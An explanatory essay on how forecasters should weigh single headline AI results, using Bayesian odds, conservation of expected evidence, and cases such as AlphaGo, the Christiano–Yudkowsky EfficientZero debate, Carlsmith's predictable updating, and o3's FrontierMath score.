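# How much one dramatic AI demonstration should change a forecast

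## The question and the terms it needs

An AI forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do particular things, or of how capable they will be by a given date. Forecasters extend past trends, ask experts, or do both. Governments, companies and researchers use the forecasts to decide what to prepare for. Most new evidence comes in small amounts, such as a test score slightly above the last one. Occasionally a single result draws worldwide attention, and everyone with a forecast has to decide whether to change it and by how much.

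On 27 January 2016 a forecaster expects computers to master the board game Go in about ten years. She then reads a news story, perhaps DW's *AI program beats champion at Go* (2016), and learns that AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, has beaten the professional player Fan Hui by five games to nil. Her guess was an ordinary one, since DeepMind's own paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), reports that such a win had been expected to take a decade or more. What should she now believe about Go, and about the other things she has forecast, including a machine that can do most of what people do?

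She may be unable to answer even the question about Go, because she never defined "master". If it meant beating a professional in an even game, that has already happened, and her forecast was wrong by ten years. If it meant beating the best player alive, the question is still open, though that event now looks much closer.

### Forecasts, priors and trend lines

A forecast is a claim about the future that has a date or a probability and is definite enough for later events to show how good it was. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) says that a dated forecast needs a target, a progression axis and a threshold rule as well as a set of scores. For Go, the target might be the strength of the best program in even games against people. The axis is what the forecaster plots progress against, usually calendar time but sometimes the computing power used in training.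 The threshold rule defines what counts as arrival, such as winning a five-game match against the top-ranked player. A forecast of "about ten years" has an axis but leaves the target and threshold rule mostly unspecified.

A forecaster's prior is the probability she gives to something before seeing a new result. Suppose she gave a 5% chance to a program beating the world's best Go player by the end of 2017. (This and her other probabilities below are invented.) If she reads the news and moves to 60%, her update is the change from 5% to 60%. A phrase like "ten years" doesn't give a prior, because it leaves out how sure she was. An early success should make her revise more if she meant "almost certainly between nine and eleven years" than if she meant "anywhere from two years to thirty", because the wider range already allowed for it.

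A prior can come from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a relevant set of past cases. If newspapers had called twenty earlier AI results milestones, and wide practical change had followed two of them within five years, the base rate would be 10%. But more than one set can be relevant. AlphaGo's win was a program's victory over a human champion, a new learning method beating an old record by a wide margin, and a company announcement. Each of these sets may have a different base rate, and the forecaster can't tell from the result which one to use.

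Another source is a trend line, which a forecaster fits to past scores on one metric and extends forward. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single capability scale. The leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and extending that line gives a gain of about 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. The paper also reports that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. That is a respectable record, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A trend line is therefore a good starting point for a prior, but it is weakest when a startling result appears, which is when the forecaster most wants to rely on it.

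A headline result is a single AI achievement that draws wide attention, whether a match, a benchmark score, a proof or a demo. The definition doesn't specify how important the result is or the conditions under which someone obtained it, which headlines tend to omit. Costa treats a benchmark score as an observation that depends on the model, the test, the procedure and the date, rather than as a fixed property of the model. Conditions also matter outside benchmarking. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in the formal games, the score that news stories led with, but only 3–2 in a set of faster, informal games.

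### The Elo scale

Wins and losses against human champions are a poor way to track a program's progress. A program could improve from beginner to strong amateur over ten years and still lose every game to professionals. Forecasters who study games therefore prefer a measure of strength that shows improvement before the famous match.

The usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the score that the stronger should expect against the weaker. In its common form the rule is

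expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. With a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76% of the points. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same figure for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

A draw counts as half a point, so 76 points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 91%. Silver and colleagues used a scale of this kind for Go, and equated a gap of 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur rank.

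The scale has two limits that matter whenever a forecaster applies it to a headline. First, ratings have meaning only within a pool of players whose results connect them, so a chess rating of 2800 can't be compared with a Go rating of 2800. Second, a short match gives only a rough estimate of the gap between two players. If draws are impossible, as they were under the scoring rules of the Fan Hui match, a player exactly as strong as the opponent wins all five games about 3% of the time, a player 200 points stronger about 25% of the time, and a player 400 points stronger about 62% of the time. A 5–0 score is therefore good evidence that the winner is the stronger player, but rather weak evidence of how much stronger.

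### Three things a result can move

AlphaGo's win bears on three of the forecaster's beliefs, which need separate treatment. The first is her forecast for the metric itself, here the playing strength of Go programs. The second is her estimate of how well AlphaGo's method, a combination of neural networks and search, will work on problems other than Go. The third is her forecast for AI in general.

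She should change her forecast of the metric a lot. A 5–0 win over a professional would have been close to impossible if the best programs were ten years short of professional strength, but unremarkable if they had already reached it. Because the evidence fits the second possibility so much better, it would not be rash for her to go from 5% to 60% on a program defeating the world's best player within two years.

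She might also have a forecast about AI in general, such as a 20% chance that machines will be able to do most paid work by 2040. A strong Go program in 2016 is compatible with both a world where that happens by 2040 and one where it happens only in 2080. It is slightly more likely in the faster world, where most advances would come earlier, so it justifies a small update, perhaps from 20% to 22%. (Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of such updates.) The same five games can therefore move one of her forecasts by 55 percentage points and another by two without inconsistency.

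Whether two points are too few depends on the method, and informed people disagreed about this in 2016. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the win, Hassabis (2016) said the most significant part of the achievement was its use of general machine-learning techniques, which he hoped to extend to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. He had a company to promote, but there were reasons to believe the point besides his word. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen dismissed two popular reasons for being impressed, that Go is harder than chess and that the win came ten years early. He argued that neither shows whether the technique has wider uses. The technology of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had proved useful for little besides chess. Nielsen expected AlphaGo to be different because its networks learned to judge positions from examples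 and from playing against themselves, and similar networks had already learned to play Atari video games and imitate painters' styles.

John Langford was less persuaded in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. Researchers had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many random continuations, worked unusually well in Go, so success there might not carry over even to other board games. He also pointed to DeepMind's Atari results, which he found unimpressive on about a quarter of the games. He guessed this was because the programs explored only by making small random changes to what they already did, and so missed rewards that took a long, unobvious sequence of moves to reach.

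Nielsen and Langford agreed more than their titles suggest, since Nielsen also warned against concluding that general AI was a few years off. "Intuition" covers many different abilities, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the rest. So although computers could already handle logic, AlphaGo did not show that they now had intuition as well and that nothing else was left to solve. A forecaster could accept this and still raise her estimate of the method considerably. But she could not raise her estimate of AI in general by as much, because an excellent method can leave unsolved the problems that are holding up the rest of the field.

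### Overreacting and explaining away

A forecaster who confuses these beliefs can go wrong in either direction. She can treat every headline as a turning point. If each one brings her date for general AI forward by two years, and she reads five in a year, her date moves ten years closer, more because of the news than because of the technology. Anyone who plans by such a forecast will have to keep replacing the plan. Langford also worried about harm to the whole field. He had seen a comment on the website Slashdot saying that true AI now needed no more big breakthroughs, and he expected such talk to lead to disappointment and a cycle of overpromising and bust.

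Or she can explain every headline away. She can say that it was only a game, that the company spent a fortune on hardware, or that the test was easier than it looked. Each excuse may be true, which makes the habit hard to break. But if she has an excuse for every result, no evidence can change her forecast, and she loses time to prepare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that repeated underestimates of AI have undermined planning in this way. Its main example is a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two hard benchmarks. One of the actual scores, 50.3%, landed in the far tail of their distributions. In a follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasters as a group were again too low, but the two results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own predictions, close to the middle, so a tendency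 to forecast too low is evidently correctable.

It is harder to show from a single case that someone made either error. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" but predicted that Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, would beat it in March. AlphaGo won that match by four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* records. Fotland may have changed his forecast too little. But Lee was a far stronger player than Fan Hui, and a forecaster could reasonably have given Lee a 60% chance and made the same prediction. One outcome cannot distinguish a bad probability from bad luck, so any judgement about how forecasters should react requires a longer record.

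Four well-documented episodes supply part of that record. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after chess programs had improved steadily for decades. AlphaGo's arrival can be compared with the ratings and dated predictions for computer Go from before 2016. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, when the contest was too young to have much of a trend. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 performed new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, although its makers had most carefully measured the trend in how well such models predict text.

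## Calculating how far one result should move a forecast

After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the forecaster raised one probability from 5% to 60% and another from 20% to 22%. Bayes' rule shows what she had to believe about those five games for both changes to be right. The rule is simplest with odds, which set the probability of a hypothesis against the probability of its rival. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it is slow, her odds on "fast" are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In odds form the rule is

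odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if progress is fast, divided by its probability if progress is slow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she thinks a striking result has a 50% chance of appearing this year if progress is fast and a 25% chance if it is slow. The ratio is 2, so if the result appears, her odds of fast progress double from 1:4 to 1:2, and her probability rises from 20% to 33%. A year without such a result has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 75% chance if it is slow. That ratio is two-thirds, so if no such result appears, her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:6, and her probability falls from 20% to 14%.

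The rule can also be used backwards to check updates that people make by feel. Going from 5% to 60% raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:2, which takes a likelihood ratio of 28.5. To be consistent, the forecaster had to think AlphaGo's win was 28.5 times as probable if a program would soon beat the world's best player as it was if none would. Her move from 20% to 22% on machines doing most paid work took a ratio of only about 1.13.

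With several results, she multiplies her odds by each ratio in turn. Two results with a ratio of 2 each would take her from 20% to 50%. But the second ratio has to allow for what she learned from the first. If another laboratory copies the method and gets the same score a month later, the second ratio is close to 1, because that was likely to happen whether progress is fast or slow.

### Conservation of expected evidence

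At the start of the year, she can work out how likely the striking result is. She thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is fast, which would give the result a 50% chance, and an 80% chance that it is slow, which would give the result a 25% chance. The chance of the result is therefore 10% plus 20%, or 30%. So she has a 30% chance of ending the year with a 33% forecast of fast progress, and a 70% chance of ending it with a 14% forecast. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average 20%, the same as her starting forecast.

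They have to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and on the dangers of AI, named the principle in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and derived it in a few lines. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The left side is the probability now, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold later. If that average were higher than her present figure, her present figure would be wrong. She can still expect a move in one direction, as long as a less likely but larger move in the other direction balances it. In the example, a 30% chance of rising 13 points offsets a 70% chance of falling 6.

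Yudkowsky used the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631 to illustrate the mistake of treating opposite outcomes as evidence for the same conclusion. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, because witches would pretend to be good. Anyone following a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and it sounded like evidence. Spee could see the problem because he heard many confessions. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she counts every breakthrough as a sign of acceleration and every quiet year as a sign that the laboratories are hiding their best work. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand which outcome would lower her probability.

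The same arithmetic explains why an impressive result may barely change a forecast. Suppose that records on some benchmark fall every few months, so that a new record this year has a 90% chance if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. A new record would raise her probability of fast progress from 20% to 22%, while a year without one would lower it to 11%. The year without a record would be more informative, even though it would make no news. A result can also be surprising without being informative. If it had a 2% chance under both hypotheses, it would astonish her but leave her probability unchanged.

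### The dispute over EfficientZero

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to settle how much one new result should count, in an online chat whose transcript is public. Christiano expected AI to approach world-changing ability gradually, because many people would work on anything so valuable and make the easy improvements early. Yudkowsky thought large jumps were quite possible right up to that point and might come from a small group.

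*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will unfold and searches those predictions for good moves. The test, Atari 100k, covers 26 video games and allows about two hours of play on each. Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0% and a human tester with about two hours' practice gets 100%. EfficientZero averaged 194%. The previous best program, SPR, had averaged 70%, and MuZero averaged 56% under the same limit. Of the changes made to MuZero, training the program to predict the game's next state as well as the rewards contributed most. Without that change, the average fell to 88%.

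On 3 November Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, this looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". He had compared EfficientZero's 100,000 frames of play with the 200 million that DeepMind had used for MuZero, a gap of 2,000 times. The benchmark allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, so the gap is 500 times. More importantly, MuZero had reached a higher score with its data, and nobody knew how much it would have needed to match EfficientZero. Yudkowsky had noted this problem himself and asked how many frames an older program needs to reach the new program's score, which is the right measurement. The paper's first author replied that the team had not measured this. The essayist Gwern Branwen extended a line on one of the paper's graphs and estimated a gap of about four times.

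Christiano could accept a fourfold gain in efficiency. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best program of a year before, which had been perhaps four times as efficient as its own predecessor, so another factor of four was not extraordinary. He also argued that the record had been easy to beat. MuZero's makers had not been trying to make it learn from tiny amounts of data, and the record belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group. SPR predicted games in more detail than MuZero but did not search, so just combining the two should have brought a substantial gain.

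His guesses about past rates fit an independent measurement fairly well. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to compare how many frames successive programs needed to reach a fixed Atari score, and found that efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, efficiency would have grown by 2.5 to 5.3 times in the two years between MuZero and EfficientZero. The comparison is loose, since Dorner used 57 games and mostly much longer training. The paper also gives each side some support. Progress was less smooth than the average suggests, and nearly stopped in 2016. But two of the large gains in the low-data range in 2019 came from retuning Rainbow, a program from 2017, and Dorner attributed them more to renewed attention than to new ideas. Christiano would expect this of a measure that few people had been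 trying to improve.

He also complained more generally about how forecasts were scored. He thought a fourfold jump in a year was more or less likely depending on how fast the field had been moving and how many people had been aiming at the target. If he gave such jumps a 10% chance, some would still happen, and Yudkowsky could not gain much credit by pointing to one. To gain credit, Yudkowsky had to have given them more than a 10% chance, and then he also had to lose credit for each year without one.

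Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano could excuse a jump because few people worked on the problem, then the line of research that leads to world-changing AI might also be one that few people work on until late. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract more effort than language models had in 2021, and said he would be truly surprised if clever insights in uncrowded fields produced big applications. Yudkowsky compared the situation to human evolution. An investor who wanted fast animals would have bred cheetahs and ignored early humans, because intelligence didn't let humans travel faster than cheetahs until they had a great deal of it. Christiano replied that mediocre versions of general AI would already be valuable for speeding up research, so investors would not have to wait. The disagreement had moved from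 Atari to whether half-finished general intelligence is worth money.

Yudkowsky also argued that if EfficientZero counted for little because nobody was making money from Atari, then smooth graphs from other unprofitable areas should count for little too, and Christiano could not cite them as support. This seems right. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, which defends the general pattern but not the use of any particular graph from an unprofitable area. He preferred to bet on the future, and offered to bet on almost any question about machine learning.

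Yudkowsky also replied that trouble would most likely start when some innovation made a necessary step possible for the first time, using a great deal of computing power. The paper announcing it might report an improvement of only 20%. If he is right, a forecaster who waits for large jumps on benchmarks may be watching the wrong quantity. But the argument also weakens his original use of EfficientZero, since it implies that the size of a benchmark gain is not a reliable sign of its importance.

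On 5 November, after Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy asked why a factor of four should shock anyone, Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and didn't count against Christiano's view, though he did not regard the factor as established. Three weeks later Christiano listed what had turned out as his view suggested: the gain was probably much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had published similar results almost at once, and DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about this measure before. "You win a Bayes point," Yudkowsky wrote. He blamed his mistake partly on how exciting news gets exaggerated before it reaches people, but conceded that his model of AI had allowed a jump that mostly hadn't happened.

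### The cost of predicting jumps that do not come

He added a defence that needs to be quantified. Even if progress is jerky, it will look slow almost every week, so Christiano's forecasts should do slightly better most of the time and Yudkowsky's should do much better once every year or two. Only a long record can show whose forecasts are better overall.

Suppose that in any year a benchmark has a 10% chance of a jump on the gradual view and a 30% chance on the jumpy view. One jump favours the jumpy view by 3 to 1. A quiet year has a 90% chance on the gradual view and 70% on the jumpy one, so it favours the gradual view by about 1.29 to 1. That is a small amount, but it accumulates, and between four and five quiet years cancel one jump. Over ten years with a single jump, the calculation for the jumpy view is

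3 × (0.7/0.9)⁹ ≈ 0.31,

which favours the gradual view by about 3 to 1. The same jump that looked like strong evidence for one side belongs to a decade that supports the other. With no jumps in ten years the gradual view would lead by 12 to 1. With two, the jumpy view would lead by 1.2 to 1, and with three by 4.6 to 1. Yudkowsky's position can therefore win, but he needs the other jumps as well as EfficientZero.

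Gains on Atari 100k have been smaller since. The results table in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) gives average scores of 225% for BBF, a program from 2023, and 243% for the new system. These are gains of 16% and 8%, compared with 176% in 2021, and BBF's median score was lower than the original EfficientZero's. The new system still held the record in 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and raised its score, averaged over the middle half of results, from 0.84 to 0.96 of human level, but this took about eight times the computing time.

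If EfficientZero counts as a jump and 2022, 2023 and 2024 count as quiet years, the 3-to-1 advantage shrinks to about 1.4 to 1. This figure is rough. Yudkowsky objected during the dispute that a percentage gain in score is a poor guide to how much data an older program would need, and this applies to the small gains as much as the big one. The years also may not be independent. Dorner describes a new family of methods in 2017 that other researchers quickly improved and combined, so jumps may come in clusters. If they do, a run of quiet years is weaker evidence than the multiplication implies.

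### Moving before the demonstration

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to results that have not arrived. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered people who had become much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. Their reaction made sense if they had not expected a system that capable. But many had expected one, and would also have predicted that even better systems would follow. Carlsmith argued that anyone who can foresee a future system changing their forecast should already have made most of that change.

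His example was GPT-6, which was then some years away. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If asked directly, though, she may say 10%, because the future system is an abstraction and doesn't frighten her. Or she may do the calculation but guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, which gives 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is scary, and her estimate rises to 50%. In principle, a bettor could profit from this. Today she would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to take place at $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary. She expects to value the ticket at $20 at that point, but she would actually value it at $50.

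The same check works for less alarming forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will do most paid work by 2040. She is 70% sure that an AI system will run a small company unaided within a year, and she knows that seeing this would raise her forecast to 30%. Her numbers are inconsistent, because 70% of 30% is 21%, which exceeds 20% even before she counts the case where the demonstration doesn't happen. If its absence would lower her forecast to 10%, her forecast should be 24% now. The demonstration would then raise it by six points instead of ten.

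Carlsmith said that it isn't necessarily a mistake to expect your estimate to move in a particular direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. He borrowed another example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will announce it. One waterfall in ten would be deadly, so the passengers have an 8% chance of dying. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero. They can reasonably expect to become more worried, but only by two percentage points. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and disaster is unlikely may be in the same position.

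A forecaster should also give no more than a 1/x chance that her probability will later be x times as large. If she is at 2% but sees a 50% chance that next year's systems will raise her to 10%, that possibility alone contributes 5 percentage points to the average of her possible future forecasts, so 2% is too low. Carlsmith found a similar fault in his own work. In a 2021 report, he had put catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the arrival of the relevant AI systems by then at 65%. Together, these implied that he would put the risk of catastrophe at about 8% once he saw such systems. On reflection, he expected to be far more worried than that.

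The argument assumes that the later reaction will be the better one. A forecaster who expects to overreact later and updates now just makes the mistake sooner. For example, a person with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise when she boards, but she shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith said that deciding when to trust the later reaction is a matter of judgement. He generally trusted his future self, who would have more information, and he accepted that he must also do so when his future self is less afraid. He noted that machines beating people at chess proved to be weaker evidence of other things than some had thought.

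### Likelihoods chosen afterwards and hypotheses left out

Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into an update, but the forecaster has to estimate the likelihoods, and the answer depends heavily on them. In the opening example, the result had a 50% chance if progress was fast and a 25% chance if it was slow, which moved her forecast from 20% to 33%. If she had put the second figure at 40%, her forecast would have risen only to 24%. At 5%, it would have risen to 71%. If she picks that figure after reading the news, she can pick one that gives the conclusion she wants, perhaps without noticing.

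She can also choose how narrowly to describe the event. Christiano noted that he had given far less than a 10% chance to someone publishing this particular Atari result. The figure of 10% or more was for something broader, the share of progress in the field that would come from jumps of this size. A narrow description makes any result look improbable, and the ratio depends on whether she narrows the description equally under both hypotheses.

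Christiano doubted that Yudkowsky would trust judgements made in hindsight, which is one reason he kept asking for predictions in advance. By that standard his own case was mixed. He produced the sequence of four, two and four after the result, as a guess from memory. But he had also guessed on the first day that MuZero's developers had not been trying to make it learn from little data. The next day another participant, Beth Barnes, reported that a friend at DeepMind said researchers there had tried the key addition before they were focusing on data efficiency, saw no benefit, and ignored it for a while. Christiano had also suggested combining SPR with MuZero, and DeepMind's own similar paper tested that combination and found roughly a twofold gain over MuZero alone. Those guesses could have failed, so they deserve more credit than the sequence.

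Writing the likelihoods down first fixes much of this, but it does not help with a hypothesis the forecaster never listed. Suppose she had overlooked a third possibility, that AI is improving quickly on the kinds of task that make good demonstrations and slowly on everything else. She now gives it 20%, leaves "fast" at 20% and cuts "slow" to 60%. If a striking result has a 90% chance under this third hypothesis, and the other two likelihoods are unchanged, the result raises "fast" only from 20% to 23%, while the third hypothesis rises from 20% to 42%. EfficientZero was a similar case. Yudkowsky began by asking whether progress was smooth or jumpy, but the explanation that gained the most support was that few people had been working on the measure.

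If a result was very improbable under every hypothesis the forecaster listed, she may have left out the right one. Suppose the result had a 1% chance under one hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the other. The likelihood ratio is still 10 to 1, but she has more reason to doubt her list than to trust the ratio. She can reserve some probability for explanations she hasn't thought of, but she has to guess how likely the result would be under them.

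Carlsmith recognised that numbers like these can be nearly meaningless. He imagined someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, and who says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, she has made an update she should have thought almost impossible, but she never seriously held the first number. Carlsmith more than doubled his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe soon after publishing it, a change that should have had less than an even chance of happening under the 1/x rule. He allowed that some new evidence might explain the change, but thought it might be better just to say "oops". A forecaster who finds that her old estimate was careless should replace it, even if she cannot defend a likelihood ratio that would produce the new one.

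## How headline results are selected, and what that does to their weight

So far the forecaster has assigned likelihoods to results she was already watching for. But most headline results reach her because a laboratory thought them striking enough to announce and a journalist thought them striking enough to report. This creates a selection effect that distorts what she sees, since laboratories seldom announce failed runs and journalists don't write stories about benchmarks that moved as expected.

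### Selection across metrics

Suppose people watch 50 metrics, and each has a 2% chance a year of a surprising jump if AI progress is slow. The chance that none jumps in a given year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one jump is about 64%. Even if progress is slow, some metric will therefore jump in most years, although any metric named in advance has only a 2% chance of doing so.

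Suppose also that fast progress would double each metric's chance of a jump to 4%. If the forecaster picks one metric in January and it jumps, the likelihood ratio is 2, and her probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 33%, as before. But if she only hears in December that some metric jumped, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one jump, which is 87% if progress is fast and 64% if it is slow. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises her probability only to 25%.

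She can learn more by checking the metrics that made no news. She should expect about two jumps a year if progress is fast and one if it is slow. If the headline jump is the only one among the 50, the ratio is about 0.73, and her probability should fall to 15%. Two jumps would raise it to 27% and three to 43%.

These figures are right only if the metrics are independent, and they aren't, because one new model can raise the scores on a dozen mathematics tests in the same week. If the 50 metrics behave like ten independent ones, the chance of at least one surprise in a slow year drops to 18%, and the ratio for "something jumped" rises back to 1.8. But several jumps on related tests are then only slightly stronger evidence than one jump.

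### Selection across attempts

Suppose the forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to solve a certain kind of problem half the time or only 5% of the time. If it had one try and succeeded, the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, which would raise her probability for that rate from 50% to 91%. If it had 50 tries and she hears only about the best, the ratio is 1.08, because even a system with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Her probability would then rise only to 52%. If the company doesn't disclose the number of tries, and she thinks one and 50 equally likely, the ratio is only about 1.5.

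The 92% figure assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but real tests mix easy problems with hopeless ones. The research institute Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that a single run solved 29% of the problems. If every problem had a 29% chance of being solved on each run, two runs would have solved about half the problems and ten runs nearly all. Instead, two runs solved 35%, and all 32 solved 46%. Repeated tries can therefore inflate a headline about one borderline problem far more than a score on a whole test.

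Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports the cost of failed attempts. Epoch gave five models one attempt each at 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised its total to five. Astra succeeded on all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but on only one of three at each of two others. It failed 172 times on the 63 problems it never solved. One of the solutions cost $363, and a headline with that price would have been accurate. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

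### What one success proves

A correct proof is still correct however many failed attempts came before it, so one is enough to refute the hypothesis that no present system can prove a theorem of that kind. Similarly, one win against a professional in a fair match shows that a program can beat a professional, although a single win picked from many matches would leave open which player is stronger. The same success can therefore settle whether something is possible while barely changing an estimate of how reliably, cheaply or widely a system can do it.

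A single success may also be evidence of future reliability. Epoch argued that if a model can find the right ideas for a problem even once, a future model is more likely to find them regularly. By October 2025, 57% of the FrontierMath problems had been solved by at least one model on at least one run, nearly twice the best score on a single run.

Failing to solve a problem is weaker evidence that a model can't solve it than succeeding is that it can. Epoch took ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, bringing the total to 132 per problem, without a single success. As Epoch pointed out, this result cannot distinguish a zero chance of success from a small one. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,024 tries. Such a model would fail 132 times in a row with probability 88%, so 132 failures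 favour "impossible" over "one in a thousand" by only 1.14 to 1.

A different prompt can also turn failure into success, so someone who tries only the plain question may underestimate a model. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price got results from GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Price then had a fresh copy of the chatbot check the solution, and repeated this until he had one that looked workable.

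A model sometimes fails because of a part of the test that has little to do with the ability in question. Epoch's Erdős test requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When an OpenAI model solved a well-known Erdős problem in May 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model could find the mathematical idea and still run out of money while writing the proof in Lean. Failures are better evidence of a real limit when they persist after people have varied the prompts, budgets and form of answer.

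### o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a math benchmark Epoch had introduced the month before. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3* that rival models had scored about 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that it scored about 10%.

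The two tests used different models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier o3 on its own benchmark. The foundation said OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and products, and every released version used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI agreed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

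Epoch offered further explanations in the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer on each problem, or used a more powerful scaffold (the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools). It might also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the larger set, those 45 answers would have given o3 a score of about 16%, even if it had failed every new problem.

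The two scores may both be right. The December score was evidence of what OpenAI could get from an unreleased model with an undisclosed amount of computing, and the April score was evidence of what a customer could get. A forecaster interested in what customers could get should have discounted the announcement only a little, because even 10% was well above 2%. By October 2025, GPT-5, which anyone could use, had reached 29% in a single run, so the December result was less than a year ahead of the public models.

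OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which became public only on the day of the o3 announcement, was another reason for caution. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see both the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Such access could inflate a score, but a later check of another model found no clear sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems outside the holdout and 42% of those in it. On the hardest tier it did better on the holdout, solving 55% compared with 25% of the other problems. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about the benchmark, but it doesn't show how OpenAI obtained o3's score.

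Because most of the problems are secret, outsiders also have trouble knowing what a higher score means. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives the example of a new model going from 30% to 60%. The model might be only slightly better at proofs, or it might have already solved the unexpectedly simple problems and now be reasoning like a researcher. Epoch's records of which problems models have solved before help a little. The new model is mainly more reliable if its gains come from problems that some earlier model had solved, but it can do something new if they come from problems that none had.

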